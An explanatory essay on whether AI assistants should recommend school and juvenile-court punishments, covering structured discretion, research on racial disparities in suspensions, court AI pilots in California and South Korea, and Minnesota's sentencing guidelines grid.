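# Should AI assistants recommend punishments? Structured discretion, bias and official reliance on advice in schools and juvenile courts

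## What a punishment recommendation is and who gives one

A punishment recommendation is advice that names a penalty, or ranks several penalties, for a particular person and incident. Schools and courts used such advice long before computers. For example, a probation officer might recommend to a judge that a boy get six months' supervision, or a dean might advise a principal to suspend a student for three days for fighting. AI assistants built on language models (programs that write text in answer to a request) can now give such advice in seconds to anyone who types in the facts.

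Some people hope this would make punishment more even, since adults respond very differently to similar misbehaviour, and American schools suspend Black students more often than white ones. Others expect the models to reproduce prejudices from their training text and busy officials to accept their recommendations. Legislatures, courts and school districts have already spent decades trying to constrain human judgment with sentencing guidelines, risk scores and penalty charts, and the results were mixed.

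### A phone, a swear word and one earlier referral

In an invented case, a 14-year-old is using a phone in class and refuses to hand it over. The teacher asks again, and the student swears at the teacher in front of everyone. Nobody is hurt. The student has one earlier referral, which is a written report from a staff member asking an administrator for a decision. The school's code of conduct lists both defiance and abusive language toward staff, and for either one it permits responses from a call home to a three-day suspension.

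The assistant principal who receives the report could ask an AI assistant which rule covers the incident and get the two entries. She could ask what the code permits and get a list: a call home, a meeting with the parents, detention, a day of in-school suspension, or up to three days out of school. She could ask what she should do and get "two days' suspension". Or she could ask it to write the letter to the family that imposes the penalty.

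Of these answers, only "two days' suspension" is openly a recommendation, but the others can become one. A list of responses implies a recommendation if it starts with the most suitable one instead of following the code's own order of severity, and so does a remark that schools "typically" suspend for this. Even finding the rule can influence the penalty. In a district where penalties start at suspension for abusive language and at a phone call for defiance, whoever chooses between those entries largely determines the penalty.

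The letter is harder to classify. If the assistant principal has typed "one day's detention, Thursday", drafting it is clerical work. If she has typed "write the suspension letter for this referral", the model has to choose a number of days and will probably supply reasons as well. She can still change the number, but editing a finished document is a different task from deciding. In LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a Los Angeles judge raised this worry about draft rulings, saying that courts would take the draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis".

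### Who decides at each step

The penalty comes late in a disciplinary case, after other people have made choices that shape it.

The teacher first decides whether there will be a case at all. Many teachers would let the swearing go or talk to the student after class, leaving no record. A teacher who writes a referral also chooses the words. "Swore when asked for phone" and "defied repeated instructions and verbally abused staff" could both describe the same incident. An administrator, usually an assistant principal or dean, then decides what happened and whether it broke a rule. In American public schools, a student facing even a short suspension has a constitutional right to hear the accusation and answer it, so the student might explain at this stage that a parent was in hospital and the phone was the only way to get news. The same administrator usually sets the penalty, although long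 suspensions and expulsions tend to go to a hearing officer or the school board. Parents can appeal to the principal or the district office under rules that vary from place to place, but a two-day suspension may well be over before anyone hears the appeal.

An AI assistant that gets only the referral therefore has only the teacher's version. If the assistant principal pastes in the referral before talking to the student, the AI recommends a punishment on the assumption that the teacher's version is correct, before the school has established what happened.

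Juvenile courts have a similar sequence with more officials. Suppose a police officer stationed at the school treats the swearing as disorderly conduct and refers the student to court. At intake, a probation officer (in some places a prosecutor) decides whether to drop the matter, handle it informally, or file a petition, the juvenile counterpart of a criminal charge. Intake staff usually make the first decision about whether the young person waits for the hearing at home or in detention (a locked facility), and a judge reviews it soon afterwards. If the case goes on, the judge finds the facts at a hearing called adjudication and then chooses the disposition, the juvenile equivalent of a sentence, which could be a warning, probation, treatment or placement away from home. A higher court can hear an appeal.

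Before disposition, the judge normally reads a probation officer's report, which commonly ends with a recommendation. A judge who asks a language model for a disposition would therefore often be getting a second recommendation. If a probation officer asks the model what to put in the report, the officer would be passing its advice to the judge under the officer's own name. That seems more troubling, because the judge may not know that a model was involved.

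### Discretion, disparity, bias and inconsistency

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among several permitted outcomes. The assistant principal has discretion to choose anything from the phone call to the three days, and the teacher has discretion over whether to make a referral.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, gave the classic account of how to control discretion in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Davis thought that lawyers had studied judges and formal rules at length but neglected the everyday choices of police officers, prosecutors and parole boards, where he saw the greater danger of injustice. He wanted to cut back unnecessary discretion and control the rest. An agency could confine discretion with rules that set its outer limits, structure it by governing how officials choose within those limits, and check it by having someone else review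 the choice. His tools for structuring discretion were mostly forms of openness, such as published policies, stated findings and reasons, and precedents that outsiders can read.

Under structured discretion, as people now use the term, the official still chooses, but with stated factors and ranges, a duty to give reasons, and review. In the phone case, the three-day ceiling confines the assistant principal's choice. A list of factors to consider and a duty to write down why a call home would not do would structure it, and a monthly district review of suspensions would check it. A model's recommendation fits poorly into this scheme. It may narrow her choice in practice without any rule doing so, and it comes with ready-made reasons, so requiring her to give reasons no longer guarantees that she did any reasoning.

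Disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups or between decision-makers, whatever its cause. For example, if a school has 200 students in group A and 200 in group B, and the principal suspends 20 from A and 10 from B in a year, the suspension rates are 10% and 5%, a disparity of two to one. If teachers had referred 40 students from A and 20 from B, then the principal suspended half of those referred from each group, and the disparity arose before the cases reached her. It came either from how the students behaved or from which behaviour the teachers wrote up, and we can't tell which from the suspension figures.

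Bias is a systematic difference in treatment caused by a characteristic that should not count. Suppose the principal receives 100 referrals with exactly the facts of the phone case, 50 from each group, and suspends 30 students from group A and 20 from group B. If the cases are alike in everything else, the gap between 60% and 40% is bias. A district that looks only at suspension totals can miss it. If the same principal received only 20 referrals from group A and 30 from group B, and suspended at the same rates, she would suspend 12 students from each group. That is 6% of the students in each group, so the totals would show no disparity.

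Inconsistency, which some researchers call noise, means different outcomes for similar cases, and it need not favour any group. For example, suppose two assistant principals each handle 50 similar phone violations, 25 from each of two groups of students. One suspends 40 students, 20 per group, and the other suspends 10, five per group. Overall, half of each group is suspended, but a student's chance of suspension is 80% with the first assistant principal and 20% with the second.

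Making punishments more consistent doesn't necessarily make them fairer or milder. If the school sent all 100 cases to the sterner administrator, the inconsistency would disappear, but suspensions would rise from 50 to 80. Similarly, a single model that advises every school in a district could spread its own severity or bias to all of them.

### Charts, scores and language models

People often speak of "algorithms" in punishment as one thing. The tools differ a good deal in what goes in and what comes out.

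A penalty chart is a table that lists the permitted response, or a short range of responses, based on the type of violation and usually the number of earlier ones. Schools call it a discipline matrix, and juvenile courts call it a disposition matrix. If the school in the phone case adopted one, the cell for defiance on a second referral might contain "detention or one day of in-school suspension". Anyone can read the chart, and it gives the same answer every time. It has no column for the parent's hospitalisation, so that fact matters only if an official is allowed to depart from the chart.

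A statistical risk score estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss court. A formula calculates it from a fixed list of facts about the person, such as age and past offences, weighted according to how earlier cases turned out. COMPAS, a commercial American program, places people on a 10-level scale of reoffending risk, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithms with Opaque Decision Processes*. In the best-known dispute over it, a Wisconsin court accepted that Eric Loomis might reoffend and sentenced him to six years in prison, and the state's supreme court rejected his claim that this violated due process. But the score doesn't specify a penalty. A score of eight out of ten could support a longer sentence or a place in an intensive treatment programme, so a judge or a chart with the score along one side is needed to convert it into a penalty.

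A language model takes in whatever text the user supplies, from just the two facts a chart needs to the teacher's whole narrative, with its adjectives, the student's name, and a remark about the family. No one has fixed in advance which of these details count. The output is also text, so it can be a rule, a list, a question back to the user, or a penalty with a paragraph of justification, and the same request may get a different answer the next day. Users can also combine the tools by pasting a chart or a risk score into the request.

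Researchers also train systems to predict what a court will decide, a field called Legal Judgment Prediction. In a review of the Korean work, Oh (2026) argues that such systems should treat guilt, the applicable legal provision and the sentence as separate targets, and that the choice of target has legal consequences. The same distinction applies in schools, where finding the rule, finding the facts and setting the penalty are separate tasks. A prediction that courts would give eight months is formally only a forecast, but it is hard to distinguish from a recommendation when a judge sees it just before sentencing.

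### Where such advice is in use or planned

The tools sold to schools come closest to the phone case. AI teacher assistants help with lesson planning, grading, letters home and paperwork. Some can also generate a behaviour intervention plan, which sets out how staff should prevent and respond to one student's repeated misbehaviour. *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, advises teachers not to use AI to generate these plans, because a good plan draws on many sources over a long period and the assistants work from limited information. It also warns that novice teachers may lack the experience to judge the plans. A behaviour plan is meant to support the student, and most of its contents are not penalties. But it can specify what happens when the student refuses an instruction again, and if the plan says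 "removal from class", the assistant has recommended exclusionary discipline, the general term for suspension, expulsion and other removals.

California courts have made larger purchases, but so far for work less closely connected to punishment. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract worth about $314,000, and Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. LAist reports that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, all in civil cases. Seven civil and probate attorneys in Riverside are trying it, mainly for research memos, and do not use it to draft tentative rulings. A Los Angeles court spokesperson described tests on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract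 also permits tests on live cases.

That account does not describe the tool naming a penalty. The Los Angeles contract does cover two kinds of criminal motion, motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. The second kind can undo a sentence but does not involve choosing one. When Riverside's court suggested criminal work for the tool, its examples included parole revocation, which would be much closer to recommending a punishment because it determines whether someone goes back to prison. Courts also use products other than specialised ones. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered a records request said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, whose Copilot is a general assistant. A user can ask Copilot about a criminal sentence as easily as about a filing deadline.

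Courts in other countries also vary in how close their tools come to recommending a punishment. The UK Ministry of Justice plans to test assistants for Crown Court judges that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*; none of those tasks involves choosing a sentence. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe Chinese court software that finds similar cases and, in some settings, drafts judgments. A draft that includes the sentence in a criminal case is in effect a recommendation, for the same reason as the suspension letter. Ferrari and colleagues attribute American courts' greater caution partly to early experience with risk assessment tools. Malaysian courts have gone furthest, with a tool that openly suggests a sentence to the judge.

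South Korea has put AI in sentencing on its official agenda but does not yet have a tool. In August 2025 an advisory panel to the judiciary recommended introducing AI gradually into criminal trials and sentencing, provided that its fairness and reliability are verified first and judges keep the final review (MLex, *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises*, 2025). That December the Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap, whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. A reoffending assessment could stop at a score, while "sentencing-system improvement" could range from a better search engine to a proposed prison term. Oh found that Korean engineers and jurists research such systems separately. No Korean study in the field has both an engineer and a jurist among its authors, and none of the legal writing evaluates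 a Korean model.

The Korean courts use a more modest system. The Supreme Court began testing it in February 2026. It searches statutes, precedents and manuals, summarises the main points and shows its sources, and Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, notes that users must check its answers. Later phases would summarise the parties' filings and check draft rulings for logical errors, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*. None of these functions recommends a sentence. Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University, would like the system to go further. He told the newspaper that letting AI deliver conclusions in summary cases would free judges for harder ones, but warned that judges might in time stop checking its work.

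The separate sentencing-support project belongs to the Sentencing Commission, which writes Korea's sentencing guidelines. The project's first budget, for 2026, was 6.578 billion won. *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026) reports, from figures that a member of the National Assembly obtained, that the commission had spent none of it and had not chosen a contractor by the end of September. The courts have asked for more money for 2027. It is not yet clear whether judges will see similar past cases, a range of sentences or a single number.

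## How adults' judgment produces unequal discipline

An AI assistant could be biased and still recommend fairer punishments than the adults it advises would have chosen. Whether it does depends on how those adults decide now, which American schools' records partly show.

### Suspensions by race, sex and disability

The US Department of Education surveys nearly every public school about discipline, usually every other year. It published the latest results, for the 2023-24 school year, around the start of September 2026, more than eight months late and as raw files without the usual national summary. Sawchuk and Stone (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Releases Data on Schools’ Racial Disparities Months Late*, noted that schools supply their own figures and that past rounds contained anomalies, so Education Week would print no numbers until it had checked the files. A month later, Mehta (2026), in *5 things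 civil rights data says about public schools*, described racial disparities in the new data as "still stark". Bennett (2026), in *Black Students in Bucks County Are Suspended About 2.6 Times the Rate*, reported that Black students in Pennsylvania were 2.9 times as likely as white students to receive a suspension, in or out of school. The ratio averaged 2.6 across Bucks County, outside Philadelphia, but reached 4.2 in the county's Pennsbury district.

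Nationally, Black students made up 16% of enrolment in 2013-14 and accounted for 40% of suspensions (Liu, Hayes and Gershenson, 2021, *From Referrals to Suspensions*). Later federal figures, probably from 2017-18, put them at nearly 15% of enrolment and 38% of the students suspended out of school (Kittelman, Markowitz and colleagues). By the later figures, a Black student was about three and a half times as likely as other students to be suspended out of school.

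Students with disabilities made up 17% of enrolment in 2020-21 but 29% of students suspended out of school, K-12 Dive reported. Their risk of suspension was about double that of other students, although many schools taught remotely for part of that pandemic year. Boys get many more referrals than girls. Black girls were the only racial group of girls with more than their share of suspensions in 2017-18, according to U.S. Department of Education figures. They were 7.4% of all students and received 13.3% of out-of-school suspensions. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found that, among girls with disabilities, Black girls had 3.6 times the out-of-school suspension rate of white girls, according to the Council for Exceptional Children (2024).

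These gaps can change within a few years. Black students' share of expulsions and out-of-school suspensions in Minnesota fell from 40% in 2018 to 32% in 2022, according to ABC News' *10 years after Ferguson, Black students still are kicked out of school*.

### How much of the gap arises before the penalty

These raw gaps all reflect a mix of how students behave, which schools they attend, whom teachers report and what administrators then decide. Liu and colleagues could separate teachers' reports from administrators' decisions because a large Californian district gave them data on both referrals and suspensions for 68,686 students over the 2016-17 and 2017-18 school years. Most earlier researchers had data only on suspensions.

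In an average year, staff referred 28% of the district's Black students and 5% of its white students at least once. Black students averaged 1.96 referrals each and white students 0.15, a ratio of 13 to one. The difference was much smaller after a referral. On average, 7% of a referred Black student's referrals ended in suspension, compared with 4% of a referred white student's.

So most of the raw gap in this district arose before administrators chose a penalty. If they had followed even-handed advice and suspended both groups at the same rate per referral, Black students would still have had about 13 times as many suspensions per head.

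About two thirds of the referral gap was between students in the same school, so segregation between schools doesn't explain most of it. Black students were still 11.5 percentage points more likely than white schoolmates to receive at least one referral in a year after Liu and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood poverty, special education, earlier test scores and the previous year's discipline. This could be bias by teachers, or a difference in behaviour that the adjustments missed. The data can't distinguish between the two, because nobody recorded the misbehaviour that teachers let pass.

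### Students of different races in the same incident

For the penalty itself, researchers have a better method. Suppose a Black student and a white student fight each other in a corridor, and the assistant principal suspends the Black student for three days and the white student for two. Black students at the school may or may not fight more often than white students, but that can't explain the extra day, since both of these students were in the same fight. Researchers collect many such incidents, take the difference in penalty within each one and average the differences. In practice they fit an equation of roughly this form:

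*penalty = incident + race + earlier record + everything else*

Each incident gets its own constant, called a fixed effect, which accounts for what the participants share, such as the school, the date and the general seriousness of the fight. The race term measures the average gap in punishment between students of different races in the same incident, after adjusting for their records.

Nathan Barrett and three co-authors introduced this approach in *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (2019), using suspension records from Louisiana. After fights involving both Black and white students, the Black students' suspensions were about 0.05 days longer on average, or one extra day for every 20 students, according to Liu and colleagues. But the comparison left out students who fought and weren't suspended, so it missed fights in which an administrator suspended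 only the Black student. The true bias may therefore have been larger.

Ying Shi and Maria Zhu applied the design to North Carolina records from 2008 to 2018 in *Equal Time for Equal Crime?* (2022). The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Summary*, which ChatGPT drafted and a research assistant edited, gives the main results. Black students were 0.4 percentage points more likely than white students in the same incident to be suspended, and their suspensions averaged 0.05 days longer. Shi and Zhu found no gap between Hispanic and white students. They also followed individual students through several incidents and compared each student's penalties by the race of the other student involved. A student's tendency to start fights or argue with the principal should be much the same in each incident, so it mostly cancels out of the comparison. Black students still got harsher penalties when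 the other student was of a different race, especially when the other student was white.

In California, Liu and colleagues studied 2,544 incidents that involved students of more than one race, and they could include students whom the school referred but didn't suspend. The suspension rate for white students was 3.2%. The rate for Black, Hispanic and other minority students (a group that excludes Asian students) was 2 percentage points higher than for white students with similar records in the same incident. For Black students alone, the gap was 2.2 points. The 2-point gap amounts to one additional suspension for every 50 students. Liu and colleagues describe it as a 67% increase, apparently after rounding the white rate down to 3%.

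The Californian estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1 point, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. Suspensions were 0.045 days longer for minority students, close to the figures from the other two states, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the bias came from decisions about high school students, and it was considerably larger for boys.

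### Similar parts and similar records

These estimates measure bias only if the students in an incident played similar parts. If the Black students had thrown the first punch more often, or the white students had apologised more readily, conduct would explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they thought it unlikely to explain the whole result. The gap was similar across different kinds of incident, some of which, like cutting class together, seldom have a ringleader.

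The students' earlier records also need to be comparable. Suppose neither student in a fight has been suspended before, but it is the Black student's third referral and the white student's first. An administrator who gets stricter with each referral would punish the Black student more, and a researcher with only the suspension records would mistake this for bias. The Californian data included earlier referrals, and adjusting for discipline earlier in the same school year reduced the estimated gap from 2.5 points to 2. Earlier records therefore explained some of the gap, but not most of it.

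It isn't obvious that researchers should make this adjustment, though. If teachers were quicker to write up the Black student in the autumn, his longer record is partly a product of bias, and adjusting for it hides some of the unfairness the researchers want to measure.

The method also misses a lot of ordinary discipline. Such a study could not include the phone case from the previous section, because there was no other student whose penalty could be compared. It also could not include a case in which two students misbehaved and the teacher reported only one.

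Even where the method finds a biased outcome, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from the administrator who sets the penalty, the way the teacher made the referral, or both. Some evidence points to the referrals. Kittelman and colleagues analysed more than 3.5 million comments that teachers in thousands of schools had written in referrals. Teachers wrote more about incidents involving Black students than about those involving white students, and used more negative words such as "anger" and "disrespectful". The pattern was reversed for Asian and Hispanic students. The incidents themselves may have differed, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the same-incident comparisons. But any slant in the comments would carry over to an AI assistant that is given only the referral.

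### A student's second infraction

In *Two Strikes* (2015), Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt showed American teachers the school record of an invented student with two minor infractions, insubordination and disturbing the class. The records differed only in the student's name. Some teachers saw a name that Americans tend to associate with Black boys, such as Darnell or Deshawn, and others saw Greg or Jake. After reading about each infraction, the teachers rated how much it troubled them and how severely they would punish the student.

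The name made no significant difference after the first infraction. After the second, the 57 teachers felt more troubled by the student with the Black-sounding name and wanted a harsher punishment for him. A follow-up experiment with 204 teachers examined why. Teachers were more likely to call the Black student a troublemaker, and the more they did so, the more they saw his two infractions as part of a pattern. They also found it easier to imagine suspending him in the future.

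The researchers controlled the facts, so hidden differences in behaviour can't explain these results. But the experiments can't show how much the effect matters in a real school, where teachers know their students and face the consequences of their decisions. A name may suggest social class as well as race.

If teachers do respond like this in practice, a rule that punishes repeat offenders more severely isn't neutral. The student in the phone case has one earlier referral. The assistant principal would probably mention it to an AI assistant as a plain fact, and it does seem relevant. But it might also lead her to treat this student more harshly than another with the same history.

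### Defiance and possession of a weapon

A charge of defiance depends much more on an adult's judgment than a charge of weapon possession does. An administrator who finds a knife in a student's bag still has decisions to make, but usually doesn't have to decide whether the student had a knife. A teacher alleging defiance has to decide how many times a student must ignore a request, whether a sarcastic "fine" counts as compliance, and whether muttering is abuse if the teacher can't make out the words. Two honest teachers could watch the same exchange and disagree about whether a violation happened, and there is often no physical evidence to check their answers against.

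Researchers call offences like defiance and disrespect subjective, and offences like theft or weapon possession objective. The distinction is blurry, since a school still has to decide whether a penknife in a pencil case is a weapon, and under zero tolerance, a policy of fixed severe penalties, that decision may determine the punishment. But we would expect bias to have more influence where the definition is vaguer, and some evidence supports this. Kittelman and colleagues note that students of colour get more referrals than white students for subjectively defined behaviour such as defiance, as opposed to stealing or property damage. Shi and Zhu found that the penalty gaps in North Carolina were concentrated in subjective offences like insubordination rather than ones like skipping school.

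The Californian results fit less well, because Liu and colleagues found gaps for referrals of every type, not just for defiance, although their estimates for rarer offences such as drugs were imprecise. One possible explanation is that vagueness matters most when a teacher decides whether to write a referral, and that administrators then have plenty of room to treat students differently whatever the offence, since even a clear definition of theft doesn't settle whether a student should be suspended for it.

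California has also banned suspension for wilful defiance in stages, starting with the youngest children. UCLA Center for the Transformation of Schools' *Beyond the Ban* (2025) reports that suspension rates were mostly unchanged between 2017-18 and 2023-24 and that racial disparities persisted, with 12.8 suspensions for every 100 Black students in the final year, compared with 4.3 for every 100 students overall. These results are discouraging, but they don't fully test the ban, because it reached high schools only in July 2024. Staff may also have suspended students for the same conduct under another heading, and statewide rates can't show whether they did.

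### The dispute over behaviour

Some researchers think that most of the racial gap reflects differences in how students behave. The study that best supports this view is probably *Prior Problem Behavior Accounts for the Racial Gap in School Suspensions* (2014), by John Paul Wright and colleagues, which used a national survey that followed American children from kindergarten. Black students in the survey were more likely than white students to have been suspended by eighth grade, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Wright and colleagues adjusted for problem behaviour in the early grades. On this view, an administrator who suspends more Black students may simply be responding to a longer history of problem behaviour.

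However, the measure of early behaviour came from adults at school, who may have judged Black children more harshly from the start. Francis Huang reanalysed the same survey in *Prior Problem Behaviors Do Not Account for the Racial Suspension Gap* (2020) and reached the opposite conclusion.

*What Does and Doesn't Work* (Skiba, Bookser and Jordan, 2026) is the most recent reply to the argument that differences in behaviour explain unequal discipline, which it calls a myth. The briefing was published that September by the Federal School Discipline and Climate Coalition, an advocacy group, and Jordan works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania, so readers should expect a one-sided case. It cites an analysis of 326 school districts in one state, where Black students received more than their share of exclusionary discipline even after the researchers controlled for poverty. It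 also cites a study in which teachers rated their own students' behaviour, and Black students were still more likely to get referrals and suspensions than white students with the same ratings. This second study is a good answer to the claim that behaviour explains everything, because any prejudice in the ratings would have made the remaining gap look smaller.

However, Skiba and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they write that there is no evidence that Black students "earn" more suspensions through more disruptive behaviour. The studies they cite found that a gap remains after controlling for behaviour, which could be true whether behaviour explains none of the original gap or half of it.

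In *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion* (2020), Jayanti Owens and Sara McLanahan attributed 9% of the Black-white gap in suspension and expulsion to differences in children's behaviour, 21% to the schools the children attended, and 46% to differences in how schools treated and supported children who behaved similarly. These shares are rough because they depend on how well parents and teachers reported the behaviour.

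The same-incident studies give the strongest evidence that administrators treat some Black students worse for the same conduct. But the racial gaps they find are small compared with the raw ones, and the studies don't show how much of the much larger gap in referrals is due to bias. Someone could accept all three studies and still believe that behaviour explains a good part of the overall disparity. The disagreement now has practical consequences because the Department of Education issued guidance in August 2026 restricting schools' consideration of race in discipline. EdTrust opposed the guidance in *Ignoring Race Does Not Make School Discipline Race Neutral* (2026).

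### What suspension does to students

Even a small bias in who gets suspended matters more if suspensions do lasting harm, and suspended students do tend to fare worse later. Chalkbeat's *Suspensions declined last year, but NYC schools issued more lengthy punishments* (2024) reports that researchers found suspensions in New York City contributed to students passing fewer classes and raised their risk of dropping out. It adds that many studies elsewhere, though not all, also find academic harm. Skiba and colleagues cite a study in which the number of suspensions in late elementary school was the strongest predictor of suspensions in middle school. Correlations like this are hard to interpret, because whatever got a child suspended in elementary school may still be present in middle school.

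*The School to Prison Pipeline* (2019), by Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming, avoids this problem by comparing similar children who ended up in stricter or more lenient schools for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. In 2002 the school district of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, in North Carolina, redrew its attendance boundaries after a court order on desegregation ended. Many children were assigned to a different school from the one they would have attended a year earlier, and some of the new schools suspended students far more often than others.

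Children assigned to a school with a suspension rate one standard deviation higher (about the difference between an average school and one stricter than five out of six schools) were 15 to 20% more likely to be arrested and incarcerated as adults. They also completed less education. The effects were largest for boys and minority students, who were already the most likely to be suspended.

Strict discipline may still help the other students in the room, and some evidence suggests that it deters misbehaviour. In *Getting Tough?* (2022), Lucy Sorensen, Shawn Bushway and Elizabeth Gifford compared middle school principals in North Carolina. Under principals who removed students more readily, reports of minor misconduct fell. But complaints to the juvenile justice system rose and fewer students graduated from high school across the whole school, including among students the principal had never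 removed.

Both studies compare whole schools, and a strict school is probably strict in many decisions besides suspensions. We therefore can't use them to isolate the effect of a single suspension, such as two days at home for the student with the phone. They do suggest that an adviser who makes a school slightly harsher in hundreds of cases could do lasting damage.

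## Sentencing guidelines and what they changed

American states have been trying to make criminal sentences more consistent since 1980, and courts keep better records of punishment than schools do. Most of this work concerns adults convicted of felonies (serious crimes) rather than children, but it is the longest-running test of what happens when an official receives a recommended penalty before choosing one.

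### Judges before guidelines

For much of the twentieth century, state legislatures set a wide range for a crime, such as five to twenty years in prison, and let the judge choose any sentence within it. In many states, a parole board later decided how much of the sentence the person served. Supporters of this system wanted officials to fit the punishment to the individual, and no legislature could list in advance everything that makes one robbery worse than another.

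But the sentence also depended a lot on which judge heard the case. Some researchers studied courthouses that assigned cases to judges at random. Over time, every judge there should get a similar mix of cases, so large differences in their average sentences must come from the judges. Other researchers gave several judges the same case on paper and compared their sentences. According to Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, nearly all of these early studies found widespread disparities, and the defendant's race often mattered too.

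Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called judges' nearly unchecked sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". In *Criminal Sentences* (1973), he proposed a permanent commission to write sentencing rules, and a checklist of factors with numerical weights where possible. He thought computers might one day help judges apply the checklist.

### A burglary on Minnesota's grid

In 1980, Minnesota became the first state to put such guidelines into practice. The state's 13-member sentencing commission includes judges, a prosecutor, a public defender, a police chief and members of the public. It maintains a table called the grid. The rows rank felonies by severity from 1 to 11 (sex and drug offences have separate grids). The columns show the person's criminal history score, which runs from zero to "6 or more" and is mostly a weighted count of earlier felony convictions.

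The cell where the row and column meet contains a sentence in months, and the judge can usually go up to 15% below it or 20% above it without giving a special reason. Shading on the grid separates prison sentences from stayed ones. With a stayed sentence, the person normally goes on probation and the court holds the prison term in reserve. Here are some of the cells from the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Grid* (2026), in months:

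| Offence and severity level | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $5,000 or less (2) | 12, stayed | 13, stayed | 15, stayed | 21, prison |
| Second-degree burglary of a dwelling (5) | 18, stayed | 28, stayed | 33, prison | 48, prison |
| First-degree aggravated robbery (8) | 48, prison | 68, prison | 78, prison | 108, prison |

The commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Grid* (2025) sets the line between stayed sentences and prison, and the list of amendments for 2026 contains no change to it.

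Suppose a 26-year-old man breaks into an empty house, takes a laptop, and pleads guilty to second-degree burglary. A probation officer fills in a worksheet on his record and finds three earlier felonies worth one point each. On the sentencing grid, the row for his offense (5) and the column for his record (3) meet at a recommended sentence of 33 months in prison, with a range of 29 to 39. If he gets 33 months and follows the prison's rules, he will serve 22 months, or two thirds of the sentence, in prison and the rest under supervision in the community. If he was on probation for a serious enough felony when he committed the burglary, the recommendation rises by five months.

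With no record, the same man would get a stayed sentence of 18 months for the same burglary, though the judge could still send him to a local jail for up to 364 days as a condition of probation. With a score of six, he would get 48 months and spend 32 of them in prison.

A judge who wants to go outside the range, or to swap prison for probation, must identify "substantial and compelling" circumstances, state them in writing or on the record, and report them to the commission. The commission's *Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines and Commentary* (2026) lists acceptable reasons, and judges can add others. Reasons for leniency include a minor role in the crime, a mental impairment, and being "particularly amenable to probation". Reasons for severity include particular cruelty and a vulnerable victim, but the defendant has a right to have a jury decide whether those facts are true.

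The commission also lists reasons that judges should not use, including race, sex, education, marital status and employment. A judge might want to spare the burglar prison so that he can keep his job. The commission objects that poorer people and racial minorities find it harder to get work, so leniency for people with jobs penalises those without them. It worries that judges could bring the same considerations back in by calling someone "amenable to probation", so a judge who relies on that reason should show that it doesn't rest on a forbidden one.

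### Voluntary and presumptive guidelines

Minnesota's guidelines are presumptive, meaning that the recommended sentence applies unless the judge can justify a departure, although the commission's own text describes them as "advisory to the court". Judges are free to depart from voluntary guidelines. Under Alabama's voluntary system, for example, a judge had to confirm on the record that they had considered the recommended sentence, but could then ignore it, and the defendant generally couldn't appeal on that ground. With a mandatory minimum, by contrast, the legislature sets a floor and the judge usually can't sentence below it.

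By one count that Edwards and colleagues cite, eight states and Washington, DC have voluntary guidelines, five states have presumptive ones, and Alabama has both. Most states have none. Presumptive guidelines used to be more common, but the US Supreme Court made them harder to run in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004). Ralph Blakely had pleaded guilty to kidnapping his estranged wife, and the facts he admitted allowed a sentence of up to 53 months under Washington's guidelines. The judge decided that he had acted with "deliberate cruelty" and gave him 90 months. The Supreme Court held that, except for an earlier conviction, a judge can't use a fact to raise the maximum sentence unless the defendant has admitted it or a jury has found it beyond reasonable doubt. States could keep presumptive guidelines by having juries find these extra facts, or they could make the guidelines voluntary. In *United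 States v. Booker* (2005), the Court made the federal guidelines advisory for the same reason.

England and Wales use a series of steps instead of a grid. A judge sentencing a burglar first categorises the offence by harm and culpability, using lists of factors for each. Each category has a starting point and a range. The most serious category of home burglary, for example, has a starting point of three years and a range of two to six years. The judge then moves up or down for aggravating and mitigating factors, takes off up to a third for a guilty plea, checks that the total is proportionate if there are several offences, and gives reasons. Earlier convictions are an aggravating factor and can lengthen the sentence, but not by a set number of months. Courts must follow the guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Under a separate guideline for children, courts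 should concentrate more on the individual child than on the offence. If a court does lock up a 15- to 17-year-old, the suggested sentence is roughly half to two thirds of the adult one.

### What happened when guidelines arrived

The federal guidelines took effect in November 1987. A well-known early estimate of their effect comes from *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, which uses the random assignment of cases within federal courthouses. In 1986-87, just before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988-93 the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months.

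The guidelines probably made judges' sentencing more alike, but much of the difference remained. Sentences also got longer. If a gap of 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence, the average was about 29 months, and the later figures imply about 35. Congress was toughening drug laws in the same period, so the guidelines may not be the main reason for the increase. Averages can also hide disagreement. If one judge is harsh with drug dealers and lenient with fraudsters, and a colleague does the opposite, their averages could match even though each defendant's sentence would depend on which of them heard the case.

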